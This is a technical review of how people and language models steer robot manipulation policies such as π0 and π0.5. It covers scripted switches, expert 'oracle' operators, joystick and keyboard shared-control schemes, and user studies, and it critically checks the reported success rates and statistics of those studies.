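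The narrow language of robot datasets is probably part of the cause. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) warn that a policy may ignore instructions, citing work by Wanna and colleagues on the limited linguistic diversity of these datasets. Training on more varied wording helps somewhat. The version of π0 that Watts and Cui tested had already been trained on rephrased instructions, and they estimate that this raised its success rate on naturally phrased requests by 20% in relative terms. They also cite a study in which training on seven phrasings per task roughly halved sensitivity to wording.

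### Language models as operators

Unlike a script that sends one sentence, a language model can react to what the robot does next. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy trained a small vision-language model to steer π0.5 in words without changing the policy. The model receives the task and the current camera images, and writes a new command each time the policy is about to compute a chunk, about four times a second in simulation.

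They first had another model narrate videos of the robot at work, and trained the simulated operator to produce similar narration. Then they generated 16 rewordings of each full command sequence, tried them on the robot, and trained the operator on the best. The search took about 1,000 trials per task in simulation and 320 on the real arm.

An operator without this practice helped little. In the simulation used for practice, π0.5 completed 51.2% of trials with the original instruction, 53.1% when an off-the-shelf model steered it, and 63.9% when the trained operator did. On four tasks with a real arm, the final version of the system raised average success from 50% to 82.5%.

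Steering could also do harm, so Jeong and colleagues added a predictor that uses the first camera images to determine whether to steer or keep the original instruction. Averaged over four simulated settings, the policy succeeded in about 70.0% of trials without steering and 70.9% when the trained operator always steered. Success rose to 75.0% when the operator steered only if the predictor indicated a benefit, and to 76.0% with a stricter threshold. Most of the gain therefore came from not steering when it was unlikely to help. People have to make this judgement themselves, and in a study that lets them step in whenever they like, they may often make things worse.

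Updating the commands as the scene changed also helped. An operator that did so reached 75.0%, compared with 71.3% for one that rewrote the instruction only at the start. But on 7 of 13 new combinations of practised skills, the robot never succeeded, whether it ran alone, had extra training or followed the operator's commands.

Jeong and colleagues didn't compare their operator with people, and no published study seems to have compared people with a language model that steers during the run. Either could steer much better than the other. Nobody can speak four sentences a second or rehearse one task a thousand times, but a person may understand the scene better than a small model does.

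The closest available check against real people covers only the first instruction. Watts and Cui showed 37 acquaintances videos of a robot completing tasks and asked them to write how they would request each one. They then ran π0 on the 363 different phrases. The robot completed 23.0% of trials with people's phrases, 26.0% with a language model's imitation of everyday requests and 24.5% with the model's deliberately convoluted ones. It completed 36.1% with the original instructions, though there was only one of these for each of the twelve tasks. The imitation therefore approximated people's wording fairly well, though it was perhaps slightly too easy for the robot, and ordinary requests did about as badly as convoluted ones. But the participants never saw the robot fail, so the comparison can't show whether a language model rewords a failed command the way a person would.

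Language models can also reword people's requests to suit the policy. Watts and Cui had one derive ten to twenty rules from scored phrasings, including a rule to keep "plate" and never say "dish". A model then rewrote each request once under these rules. This raised success with people's phrases by a relative 20 to 25%, to roughly 28% of trials.

### What the script settles in advance

Automated tests are good at finding the limits of a policy. Other researchers can rerun the same switches in the same scenes and compare two policies without differences in operator skill affecting the result. The scores may also be close to the best that people can achieve when they steer by naming the new task. For tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning data, the search for better phrases gained only two points, so the original sentences were already close to the best. If this also holds in the middle of a task, which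 Watts and Cui didn't test, people who redirect π0.5 by naming the new task can expect to succeed in little more than 40% of ReSteer's switches, however well they phrase the request. They might do better by talking the robot through single steps.

If a switch works reliably under a script, the result is reachable, which is one of the four claims about steering. A failed switch shows only that one sentence didn't work at one moment. Whether people reach the result also depends on choices that are fixed in the script but that they would have to make themselves.

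ReSteer weights every moment equally, but people often step in only after they have seen something go wrong. Suppose a policy switches successfully in 80% of trials at the first five of the 20 moments and in 27% at the other fifteen. Its steerability score is 0.40, but someone who always steps in after the fifth moment succeeds 27% of the time.

The script also takes every goal from the training tasks and words it in the standard way. The person with the dirty bowl might instead say "not there" or "put it back where it was". No LIBERO-Goal instruction means either of these things, and the current camera image may no longer show where the object was.

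Finally, scripted switches avoid errors from misreading the scene, but they are issued without checking whether switching is a good idea. Chen, Tian and colleagues note that some switches are unsafe, such as one that makes the robot release an object it is carrying over something fragile. Their score counts only whether the robot completes task B, so a robot that drops the bowl on its way to the wine bottle can still get the maximum score.

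## Tests in which researchers do the steering

A script that sends one sentence can't react when the robot does something unexpected. The easiest solution is to have a researcher, or someone else with long practice on the system, do the steering. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues ran this kind of test on the policy they had trained on relabelled commands. They call the operator an "oracle" because they wanted to find out how well the policy performs when someone who fully understands the scene gives the commands.

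### The oracle test

The operator watches a real tabletop arm and steers it through the interface described earlier, interrupting the robot to type a command or click on the image. The two-second wait between commands also imitates systems in which a slow AI model gives commands to a faster policy.

There were four kinds of task: ordinary tasks like those in the training data, ordinary tasks with objects in unusual positions (such as a target placed high up), tasks that depend on a spatial relation (such as "the pot on the left"), and tasks with objects never named in the training data. When the operator could use any style of command, the robot completed nearly 100% of trials.

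Chen, Bhatia and colleagues then repeated the test with one style of command at a time. They published the results as a bar chart without numbers, so only the ranking is clear. Points and gripper paths worked best for unfamiliar objects, because the policy can often grasp an object it can't identify by name. Motion phrases such as "move left" worked best for spatial relations and were the best single style overall. Task sentences and subtasks never came first, but they were reliable for familiar parts of a task, such as reaching for a known object.

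Phrases as vague as "move left" worked well, even though the operator could speak only every two seconds, because the policy fills in the rest from the scene. With an empty gripper, it typically moves left and down towards something it can grasp, but if it is already holding an object, it may move left and up towards a container. If told to open the gripper near a bowl, it may first move over the bowl.

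Neither the paper nor its appendix identifies the operator or gives the number of operators or oracle trials. The paper refers to "the user" in the singular, so there may have been only one operator. The appendix reports more than 650 trials, but that total covers three sets of experiments. The number of oracle trials matters because a policy that succeeds 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

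If the result holds up, some sequence of commands completes nearly all of these tasks, so the producibility gap on them is close to zero. If other people complete fewer of the same tasks, the difference would be a steerability gap, whose size this test doesn't measure.

### Expert users with a joystick

Zhou and colleagues had two expert users test their system, which blends joystick input with a policy's movements. They don't say whether these users were co-authors. In the table below, "shared control" gives the range across the blending schemes tested, and "input" gives the intervention share, the fraction of the time the operator was giving input.

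| Setting | Policy alone | Driving by hand | Shared control | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, object moved at least 15 cm from its usual place | 22.9% | – | 93.3–94.4% | – |
| Simulation, 10 tasks with altered goals or swapped objects | 15.0% | 98.8% | 92.6–97.4% | 10.8–30.0% |
| Simulated kitchen, five tasks in a row | 63.3% | 0% (46.7% with triple time) | 76.7% | 13.7% |
| Real arm, take a marker off a plate | 50% | 100% | 100% | – |
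| Real arm, close a drawer | 25% | 100% | 80–100% | – |
| Real arm, open a cabinet door | 5% | 100% | 95–100% | – |

The experts succeeded almost every time with shared control, but on the real arm and the ten altered tasks they did at least as well driving by hand. The evidence there that the policy helped therefore comes from time and effort, not success rates. On the ten altered tasks, successful trials took 11 to 13 seconds with shared control, 31 seconds with the policy alone and 46 seconds by hand. On the real arm, shared control was significantly faster than driving by hand only for the marker.

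In the simulated kitchen, shared control beat both alternatives, but the test included only 30 chains of five tasks. The expert completed 23 chains and the policy alone completed 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These tests also can't establish how well the policy can perform at best, because the experts could override its every movement. The oracle test prevents such overrides through its two-second rule and by allowing only commands.

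Zhou and colleagues compare their experts with the 14 people they recruited for a separate study, and suggest that experience affects how efficiently people steer. In simulation, the recruits gave input 32 to 47% of the time and succeeded in 44 to 75% of trials with shared control. These results are clearly worse than the experts' on the altered tasks, but the conditions differed. The experts did ten tasks and the recruits did two. The recruits had 30 seconds per trial, and the experts must have had longer, since their successful trials by hand averaged 46 seconds. On the real arm, the two groups did different tasks, and the experts were in the room with the robot while the recruits watched through a webcam. The comparison is consistent with a large effect of experience but isn't enough to estimate its size.

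Skill with robots is also different from skill with a particular policy. Zhou and colleagues tested a man with quadriplegia who had long experience of controlling robot arms but no training with their system. On a real arm, he was 15.5% faster with shared control than with manual control and succeeded equally often, yet he preferred manual control. On NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100, he rated manual control at 27.5 and the three blending schemes at 37 to 44.

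### What such tests are good for

Measuring the steerability gap requires an estimate of the best performance that steering can achieve. A test with an expert at the controls gives a lower bound on that performance, because the expert may miss commands that work better. If someone who knows the policy well can't get the bowl into the sink with any command, recruiting 30 newcomers to try the same thing would waste their time.

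Expert tests also take less time and money than user studies. The user study in *BlenDAgger* (2026), which compares ways of correcting a robot, took each of its 15 paid participants two hours. A researcher doesn't have to be recruited or introduced to the system, and can cover many more tasks. Zhou and colleagues say they used experts because testing so many tasks, benchmarks and rival methods on participants would have been impractical.

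Finally, these tests help locate a failure. Suppose a newcomer tells the robot to grasp a screw and it picks up something else. She may have phrased the instruction badly, or the policy may be unable to grasp screws. If an expert then succeeds by pointing at the screw, the policy has the skill but doesn't connect it to the word. If pointing and guiding the gripper down step by step both fail, the problem is more likely the grasp itself. Restricting the operator to one style of steering at a time, as Chen, Bhatia and colleagues did, makes this diagnosis systematic.

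### How a researcher differs from a newcomer

A researcher knows the vocabulary the policy was trained on. Someone who has read the training labels will say "plate" where a newcomer might say "dish". There is decent evidence that this matters for the first instruction, since π0 did clearly better in Watts and Cui's test with the original instructions than with people's own phrases. A policy can also respond unexpectedly to a word that seems unambiguous. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026) describes a policy for which "left" moves the arm along a diagonal, so that a cube ends up behind the bowl. Someone who has seen this happen can allow for it. Watts and Cui tested only opening instructions, so how much vocabulary matters for corrections halfway through a task is conjecture.

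Researchers also anticipate failures. In *RoboPrompt*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) let people steer a policy by drawing a path on the camera image, marking a point or giving a rough direction. A small model turns the input into a draft movement, which the policy then refines. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users each made five attempts at steering the robot to put bread into a toaster. They got about as far with the task as experienced users did, but had to intervene more often. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to experienced users preventing failures that first-time users had to repair.

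People who foresee a failure don't always step in sooner. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated vehicle exploring tunnels. In each run, everyone saw the same recording until they stepped in, which they could do once. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The groups also differed in where they told the robot to go. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest, because the analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as if they came from four different people. The vehicle also differs greatly from a robot arm with a learned policy. Still, both studies fit the idea that experienced operators know which problems will resolve without their help.

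The choice of tasks may also inflate results. Researchers usually pick tasks after months with the robot, and they may drop the ones that never work without thinking of this as selection. Suppose steering works half the time on each of 20 candidate tasks, and a researcher tries each task three times and keeps those that succeeded every time. She will keep two or three tasks on average, and steering will still fail on them half the time in new trials. I know of no direct evidence that such selection has inflated any oracle result. Zhou and colleagues chose alterations that change a task the most, which makes the task harder for the policy but also leaves the most room for a human to help.

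*Distilling Instructions into Weights* uses a safeguard that would work here too. Seven editors used 32 starting scenes to try to repair a policy's misreadings. Someone else then scored their repairs on 64 scenes that no editor had seen.

When a command fails, an expert has a good idea of what to try next. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues give an example of what happens without that knowledge. An AI model that could issue only subtasks told the robot to grasp a screw, but the robot picked up a corn cob. The model had it release the corn and repeated the command. The robot picked up the corn again, and on the third attempt it took a mushroom. The researchers think "move up and left" would probably have worked.

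This kind of searching can lower a newcomer's success rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only one of five command styles works in a given situation and each wrong attempt has a 10% chance of knocking the object out of reach. A newcomer who tries the styles in random order needs three attempts on average to find the right one, and she succeeds 82% of the time. An expert who picks the right style immediately always succeeds, even though both operators use the same policy and have the same commands available.

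A list of commands might close part of this gap. In another experiment, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues gave an AI model examples of the command styles, notes on their strengths and weaknesses, and a history of what it had already tried. The model averaged 84% progress on a set of multi-step tasks, compared with 64% when it was limited to subtasks. This difference may overstate the benefit of a list, because a newcomer without one may still think of saying "move left", which the limited model was not allowed to do. Even with the examples and notes, the model sometimes got stuck. It would name the correct next step, but the robot would pick up the object it had just put down. Telling the robot to move away without grasping would have helped, but the model rarely came up with that command.

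The researcher may also decide what counts as success. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar problem in earlier work that ranked people by how few interactions they needed to teach a robot. Those people both guided the robot and judged the result, so a high rank could mean either skill or low standards. A researcher who steers a bowl to the edge of the sink and then decides whether it is "in" faces the same temptation to be lenient. The choice of measure also affects how successful the steering appears. In Zou and colleagues' main experiment, the robot's motion followed 97 to 100% of the prompts on average, depending on the policy, but average task progress was 52 to 90%. The idea that experimenters' expectations have noticeably affected scores in steering tests is conjecture.

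### A test that would measure the difference

Most existing studies don't allow a direct comparison of experts and newcomers, because the two groups did different things. *QuickLAP* (2025), which presents a method for learning from spoken and physical corrections, had 12 experts correct a robot arm and 15 non-experts correct a simulated car. Chan and Kao used three scenes for their own analyses and two others for their user studies. Zou and colleagues come closest. They used the same policy and environment for both groups, but their study had only six newcomers and one task.

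A better test would have three groups use the same robot, policy and interface on the same tasks:

- the system's authors
- newcomers with a list of commands that worked during development
- newcomers without the list, who otherwise get the same introduction

Someone outside the lab should write half of the tasks, and the authors the other half. The authors would have to finish their tasks before seeing the outsider's, because otherwise they could tailor their own to them. Before anyone steers, all participants could watch the same recorded runs and press a key when they would step in, as in Jiang and colleagues' study. This measures foresight separately from the choice of command. People who don't know which group a trial belongs to should score it from video, and the authors should also score their own trials on the spot. The difference between the two scores for the authors' trials would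 show how lenient the authors are.

Here are some possible success rates on the outsider's tasks, all invented:

| Authors | Newcomers with list | Newcomers without list | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 93% | 92% | Expertise makes little difference |
| 95% | 93% | 60% | Newcomers lack the vocabulary |
| 95% | 62% | 60% | Newcomers lack foresight or don't know what to try next |
| 95% | 78% | 60% | The list closes about half of the gap |
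| 60% | 60% | 60% | The limit is in the policy or the interface |
| 95% | 50% | 60% | The list gets in the way |
| 70% | 85% | 85% | The authors missed commands that work |

In the first case, an oracle test would predict well what newcomers can do, at least in the laboratory. But the researchers should also run the policy alone. If it completes 90% of the same tasks unaided, the three groups may have done well without steering much. The researchers should also count interventions, because newcomers who do about as well as the authors but need more corrections, like the first-time users in Zou and colleagues' test, may do worse on tasks where a mistake is permanent.

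If the list closes the gap between newcomers and the authors, a simple remedy is to print it on a card or have a language model translate requests into the policy's vocabulary. If it doesn't, the recorded runs help explain why. Newcomers who press the key at the same moments as the authors can tell when to step in, so their problem is probably what to say. Those who press at different moments need to learn how the robot fails, which a list of commands won't teach them.

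Equally poor results in all three groups would be most informative if the authors did much better on tasks they chose themselves. If they succeed in 95% of trials on their own tasks and 60% on the outsider's, the choice of tasks accounts for the difference, unless the outsider wrote harder ones. If newcomers also improve from 60% on the outsider's tasks to 95% on the authors', the authors' tasks are easier for everyone. If only the authors improve, they have probably learned special ways of handling those tasks.

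If a list of phrases lowers success, it might take too long to read while the robot is moving, or its phrases might work only in the scenes where the researchers tried them. If newcomers outperform the researchers, the researchers' result underestimated the best achievable performance. Researchers should then test the newcomers' successful commands in new trials to check that they didn't work by luck.

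A lab has few authors, and they differ from newcomers in more than knowledge, including how much they want the robot to succeed. So a gap between the groups doesn't prove that practice would close it. Bringing some of the newcomers back for several more sessions would show whether they catch up on tasks they haven't practised.

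## Studies of recruited operators with joysticks and keyboards

Expert operators can show how well steering works at its best, but measuring how well it works for other people requires recruited operators. In four studies from 2026, participants used a joystick or a keyboard. Two of the studies tested systems already described in this report, one by Zhou and colleagues and the other by Chan and Kao. *Assistron*, by Song, Fu and colleagues, combines a joystick with spoken commands. *Flow Control*, by Kao, Chan and Wang (2026), tests a second keyboard method.

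| Study | Participants | Practice | Tasks | Comparison conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 14 in simulation, 13 on a real arm | 3 minutes per environment | Simulation: cups onto plates, objects into drawers. Real arm: stack cups, take a pen out of a cup | Full autonomy, teleoperation |
| Chan and Kao | 7 | Up to 3 trials per task | Put a banana in a drawer and close it, swap two sponges | Full autonomy |
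| Kao and colleagues | 16 | Up to 5 trials | Put the red marker in a bowl, stack three cups | Full autonomy, teleoperation (times only) |
| *Assistron* | 17 | One session | Restore a scene in five subtasks | Voice commands alone, teleoperation |

In all four studies, people using manual controls with the policy did far better than the policy did alone. Only two report how often people succeeded without the policy, and the policy helped in one but not in the other.

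### Three ways to share a joystick

Zhou and colleagues recruited their participants, aged 18 to 37, with flyers. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' median self-rated experience was 4.5 with joysticks and 4 with robots, so many weren't complete beginners. Each person attempted each task three times by teleoperation and three times under each of three rules for combining the joystick with the policy. The researchers varied the order to balance practice effects and didn't tell participants which method was active. Participants could presumably recognise teleoperation anyway, because the arm stops when they release the stick.

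All three rules use the blending formula from the start of this report, in which α is the policy's share of the motion and 1 − α is the person's. While the person is moving the stick, α is 0 under takeover and 0.5 under equal blending. Under the agreement-weighted rule, it depends on the angle between the two motions. If she pushes 60 degrees away from the policy's direction, she gets only 5% of the control, but at 120 degrees she gets 95%. Small corrections therefore have almost no effect under this rule, while pushing against the policy gives her most of the control. Zhou and colleagues warn that under both blending rules the arm can hit an obstacle if the policy is steering around one side of it and the person pushes in a different direction. Under the agreement-weighted rule, she can escape by pushing the arm back the way it came.

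The gripper follows a separate rule. Once the person opens or closes it, the policy can't immediately reverse her choice. On the real arm, this protection lasts five seconds.

| | Full autonomy | Teleoperation | Equal blending | Agreement-weighted | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: success | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 75.0% | 65.5% |
| Simulation: intervention share | 0% | 100% | 46.5% | 42.9% | 32.2% |
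| Simulation: workload (0–100) | – | 49.0 | 53.1 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Real arm: success | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 77.4% |
| Real arm: intervention share | 0% | 100% | 45.4% | 43.0% | 44.3% |
| Real arm: workload (0–100) | – | 53.8 | 38.5 | 41.2 | 36.2 |

All three rules led to significantly more success than teleoperation on the real arm, but only the agreement-weighted rule did in simulation. There, takeover came close to significance (p = 0.067), and equal blending did no better than teleoperation.

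The formula shows why equal blending can fail. Suppose the policy pushes right at speed p and the person pushes left at speed h. The arm then moves left at (h − p)/2. If both have the same top speed and the policy is using all of it, the person can at most stop the arm. If the policy is moving at half speed, the person can move the arm left at no more than a quarter of top speed, and has only 30 seconds in simulation. Zhou and colleagues report that one of the two simulated tasks required people to push against the policy for a long time, and suggest that this is why equal blending didn't reduce workload. It probably also explains the success rate. The paper doesn't break this rate down by task, but if equal blending never worked in that task, all 37 of its successes came from the other task's 42 trials, a success rate of 88%.

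Participants' preferences mostly matched these results. In simulation, 7 of 14 people ranked the agreement-weighted rule first and 6 chose takeover. On the real arm, 6 of 13 chose takeover, 4 equal blending and 3 the agreement-weighted rule. Nobody chose teleoperation. The paper's abstract reports that workload fell by 20.8% in simulation and 28.2% on the real arm. These figures are averages over all three rules, so the two better rules reduced workload by more than 20.8% in simulation.

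The paper also reports that all three rules significantly reduced the intervention share. This is true almost by definition, because teleoperation counts as 100% even when the person pauses to think. The differences between the rules are more informative. In simulation, takeover needed the least input, perhaps because a person with full control can finish a correction sooner.

The reported success rates for the real arm don't match the number of trials. Thirteen people who each attempt two tasks three times produce 78 trials per method, but no whole number of successes out of 78 gives 34.5%, 64.3% or 77.4%. These rates do match 29, 54 and 65 successes out of 84, the number of trials fourteen people would produce. The remaining rate, 67.2%, fits neither total. If the researchers divided the successes of 13 people by 84, the correct rates would be 37.2%, 69.2% and 83.3%. The ranking of these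 three methods would stay the same, and the gap between teleoperation and takeover would grow slightly.

The paper doesn't give the number of autonomous trials either. There were probably at least 24, because a rate of 8.3% would otherwise mean one success in 12, and with so few trials the difference from 44% wouldn't reach the reported level of significance.

The time limit matters more for interpreting the results. On the real arm, successful trials by teleoperation took 42.4 seconds on average and the limit was 50 seconds, so many of the failures may have been people running out of time. In the simulated kitchen, tripling the limit nearly doubled an expert's success rate by hand. The 34.5% is how often people finished within 50 seconds while watching through a webcam, and they might do much better without the time pressure.

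### Key presses inside the policy's computation

Zhou and colleagues combine the two motions after the policy has finished computing. Chan and Kao instead insert the person's key press into the computation. Their policy, π0-FAST, describes each chunk of movement by its frequencies before converting it into tokens. For one joint with velocities A₀ to A₍H₋₁₎ over H time steps, the coefficient for frequency k is

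Â(k) = Σ A(t) × cos[(π/H) × (t + ½) × k], summed over t from 0 to H − 1

For k = 0, the cosine is always 1, so the coefficient is the sum of the velocities, which gives the overall movement. Higher values of k capture faster changes within the chunk.

When the person presses a key, the software converts the direction into a constant velocity for each joint and repeats it over all ten steps of the chunk. For a constant velocity c, the coefficient at k = 0 is H × c and the others are zero because the cosines cancel. The lowest frequency therefore holds all the information about the direction. It comes first in the token sequence, so fixing the first few tokens should be enough to set the direction.

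This would explain what happened when Chan and Kao inserted two tokens at different places in the sequence. When the tokens were near the start, they determined where the arm went. As the tokens were placed further along, the arm still picked up a block and put it in the bowl, but the tokens had less effect on its direction.

The number of fixed tokens also matters. Chan and Kao placed four blocks around a bowl, told the policy to pick up "the block" without specifying which, and had software simulate a one-second key press towards one of the blocks.

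| Tokens fixed | Arm chose the intended block | Straight-line distance ÷ actual path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.724 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.663 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.602 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.564 |

With one token fixed, the arm chose the intended block only slightly more often than the 25% expected by chance. Fixing more tokens made the arm follow the direction, but it took a longer path and sometimes overshot. The path was 38% longer than a straight line with one token fixed and 77% longer with six. The shortest chunks contain eight tokens, two of which mark the end, so fixing six can leave the policy no tokens to choose.

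For the user study, Chan and Kao fixed four tokens and halved the speed, because people needed to steer in short bursts. In the drawer task, the policy succeeded in 10.0% of trials alone and 72.5% when people steered. The median time for successful trials fell from 74 to 42 seconds. In the sponge task, the score, which measures progress through the three moves, rose from 16.7% to 93.8%.

π0-FAST alone couldn't be expected to complete the swap because it has no memory. Once the robot has moved a sponge, the policy has no record of where the sponge started. The person supplied this information, so almost any working interface would have outperformed the policy alone.

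Chan and Kao don't say how many trials they ran per condition. The steered results are consistent with 29 successes in 40 drawer trials and 45 successful moves in 16 sponge trials. Neither 40 nor 16 trials can be split evenly among the seven people, so either some did more trials than others or the researchers averaged the results in some other way. We also don't know how many successes each person had.

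Kao and colleagues apply a similar idea to π0.5, which doesn't use tokens for its movements. To compute a chunk, π0.5 starts from random numbers, x, and changes them in ten small steps until they describe a plausible movement:

new x = x + 0.1 × v(x)

Here v is the direction of change the policy has learned, and it also depends on the camera images and the instruction. Flow Control replaces some of the random starting values with the person's key press. If reaching left and reaching right are both plausible, a start near "left" usually ends in a reach to the left. If only one movement is plausible, almost every start leads to it.

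The method therefore tolerates bad input. In a test with one block on each side of a hole, π0.5 chose the right-hand block 85% of the time. A scripted push to the left made it choose the left-hand block in nearly every trial. The script kept pushing left while the arm had to carry the block rightward to the hole, but the arm still delivered it.

The same property makes it hard to change the policy's course late in a movement. When the push began one second into the movement, only 60% of the arm's paths turned towards the left-hand block. Kao and colleagues could turn all of them by also altering later steps of the computation, but they had to alter four of the ten steps after one second, six after two and eight after three. So if the policy almost always puts the bowl on the shelf, pressing "left" may do almost nothing. Altering the later steps too would probably work, but it could produce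 movements unlike any in the training data.

A person steering a robot among five blocks got the requested block in 100% of trials when the blocks were 4 centimetres apart, 87% when they were 2 centimetres apart and 67% when they touched. With the stronger version, the person got the requested block in all 15 trials with touching blocks.

The 16 participants in the main study, aged 20 to 32, each did ten trials per task with the keyboard. The policy alone put the red marker in the bowl in 53.3% of trials and a different marker in the others. With steering, the red marker ended up in the bowl in 99.4% of trials, which fits 159 successes in 160. In the cup task, success rose from 48.0% to 87.7% with steering, and successful trials took 35 seconds instead of 50. No whole number of successes out of 160 gives 87.7%, so a few trials are probably missing.

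The participants also did ten trials of each task by teleoperation with a virtual-reality controller. Kao and colleagues report how long these trials took, but not how many succeeded. They used the times to divide the participants into a faster and a slower half. The slower half was significantly faster with Flow Control than with teleoperation, taking 13 seconds instead of 25 for the marker and 35 instead of 43 for the cups. The faster half showed no significant difference.

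A related method, DiSCo, generates movements consistent with the person's recent inputs. Its project page, *disco shared autonomy*, reports better performance in simulated driving and robot-arm tasks but gives no participant data.

### People who did well without the policy

In *Assistron*, participants saw a picture of a tidy arrangement, but the robot had no access to the picture. Participants had seven minutes to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and put a pen and a tube of toothpaste into two different cups. They had no script, so they chose their own words.

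Spoken commands set the policy's instruction. The policy then moves the arm by itself until it is about to grasp or release something. If a detector finds signs in the wrist camera images that the gripper is close to an object, and the policy is about to open or close the gripper, the system pauses the gripper and prompts the person to take over with the joystick. The detector was correct on 81.2% of test images, but the person can step in at any time.

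While the person uses the joystick, the system treats her input as uncertain evidence of the movement she wants. In the simplest case, let r² be the variance of the policy's movement and σ² the variance of the joystick input. The best estimate is then

combined motion = (σ² × policy's motion + r² × person's motion) / (σ² + r²)

This is the blending formula again, with α = σ²/(σ² + r²). The more certain the policy is, the more weight it gets. But the policy may also have to choose between two quite different movements, such as passing a cup on the left or on the right. If it picks right while the person pushes left, simple blending can leave the arm heading for the cup. *Assistron* instead uses the joystick input during the policy's computation, which pulls the result towards the option the person prefers. In a separate test with the grape and the drawer, this led to shorter paths than simple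 blending.

The study compared the full system with a joystick alone, without the policy, and with voice commands alone. The voice condition was not full autonomy, because people could keep giving the policy new instructions, but it completed only 13.7% of subtasks and always ran out of time. The full system completed 91.3%. People using the joystick alone completed 96.3% and were slightly faster, averaging 306 seconds compared with 325.

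With the full system, people used the joystick 41.7% of the time and spoke 14.8% of the time, which left 43.5% to the policy. They reported significantly less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone. They also found the system easier to use and were more willing to use it again, but they trusted it less and gave it lower scores for doing what they wanted. Although it took 6% longer on average, they rated it as quicker, perhaps because the robot did part of the work.

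*Assistron* reports 17 participants, but the results seem to come from 16. Each participant attempted five subtasks, which makes 80 attempts for 16 people and 85 for 17. The three reported success rates match 11, 73 and 77 completions out of 80, but none matches a whole number out of 85. The p-value of one correlation also matches 16 participants and not 17.

The paper also argues that less skilled people benefit more, because people who were slower with the joystick alone tended to save more time with the full system (r = 0.762). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, since the time saved is calculated from the joystick time. Even if each person's two times were random, independent and equally variable, the correlation would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, because anyone who happened to have a slow run with the joystick would seem to benefit from the policy.

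Kao and colleagues' comparison of slower and faster operators has the same weakness, though their ten trials per task average out some of the luck. A better design would use one set of joystick trials to sort people by skill and a separate set to measure how much they benefit. One result in *Assistron* avoids this problem because frustration ratings aren't calculated from joystick times. People who were slower with the joystick also reported a larger drop in frustration with the full system (r = −0.564).

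### Why a study needs a teleoperation condition

In *Assistron*, people completed slightly more with the joystick alone than with the joystick and the policy together. Adding the joystick to the policy raised completion from 13.7% to 91.3%, so without the joystick-only condition, the study would have looked like a clear success for steering.

To see how large a gain can arise without any steering, imagine that the person simply watches the policy. If it is about to fail, she takes over and does the task by hand. Let a be the policy's success rate and t the person's success rate by hand. If she does as well after a takeover as she would have done from the start, the combined rate is

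a + (1 − a) × t

This is the success rate of two workers who take turns but never help each other. The table compares it with the studies' results. For Zhou and colleagues, the table uses the most successful rule.

| | Without manual input | By hand | Taking turns (calculated) | Shared control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 40% | 77.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 49% | 75.0% |
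| *Assistron*, per subtask | 13.7% | 96.3% | 97% | 91.3% |
| Chan and Kao, drawer | 10.0% | not tested | – | 72.5% |
| Kao and colleagues, cups | 48.0% | not reported | – | 87.7% |

The calculation is only a rough guide. Real turn-taking could do worse than the calculated rate, because the policy may waste time or knock something over before the person steps in. It could also do better, because the policy may already have finished part of the job. Something like this probably happened in Zhou and colleagues' study, where shared control did much better than the calculated rate. In *Assistron*, shared control did worse than both the calculated rate and the person alone. *Assistron* attributes this to moments when the policy misinterpreted what to do and people had to work against it.

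For the other two studies, we can calculate how often people would need to succeed by hand for turn-taking to produce the same results. They would need to succeed in 69% of trials on Chan and Kao's drawer task and 76% with Kao and colleagues' cups. Both rates seem achievable with a decent controller and a few minutes of practice. The red marker would require almost 99%, which is more demanding.

In both keyboard studies, the keys only set a direction, so the policy had to close the gripper itself. But we have no success rates for people working without the policy, so we can't tell whether they needed its help. We also can't tell whether the policy kept the drawer from slamming, as Chan and Kao suggest. They could test this by having people close the drawer with the keys wired directly to the arm.

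The choice of controller for the teleoperation condition also matters. Zhou and colleagues used the same gamepad with and without the policy, so the difference between the conditions comes from the policy. Kao and colleagues compared a keyboard with the policy to a virtual-reality controller without it, so both the controller and the policy changed. That comparison is still useful to someone choosing between the two systems. Comparing a keyboard with and without the policy would measure how much the policy adds, but the keyboard without it would need an extra key for the gripper and probably more keys to turn the wrist. Ideally, a study would include both comparisons.

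A tight time limit can make the policy look more helpful than it is. In *Assistron*, people using the joystick alone needed about 61 seconds per subtask, which is more than Zhou and colleagues allowed for a whole task on the real arm. The tasks differ, so the times aren't directly comparable. But with a two-minute limit, teleoperation might have succeeded as often as shared control, and the policy would then mainly have saved time and effort. Reporting success at several time limits would show whether the policy helps people complete more tasks or only complete them sooner.

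Teleoperation shows what the person can do alone. To test what the policy contributes, researchers can give it input that carries no information, because any improvement it still produces can't be due to steering. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) paired an assisting policy with simulated pilots, including one that did nothing and one that acted at random. In two simulated control tasks, one of them a moon landing, the policy raised both pilots' success rates to about what it achieved by itself, even though it didn't know the target. Both pilots also crashed much less often.

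### Does taking over count as steering?

Takeover was the most successful rule on Zhou and colleagues' real arm, but the robot ignores the policy completely while the person holds the stick. Someone who takes over at the first sign of trouble and keeps control until the end hasn't steered the policy, so one could object that such a study measures how well people drive a robot arm when the policy handles the easy parts.

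The agreement-weighted rule has nearly the same problem, because it gives the person more than 99% of the control when she pushes directly against the policy. With Flow Control, the person never replaces the policy, so success is better evidence of steering, but she may be unable to stop the arm from doing something she doesn't want.

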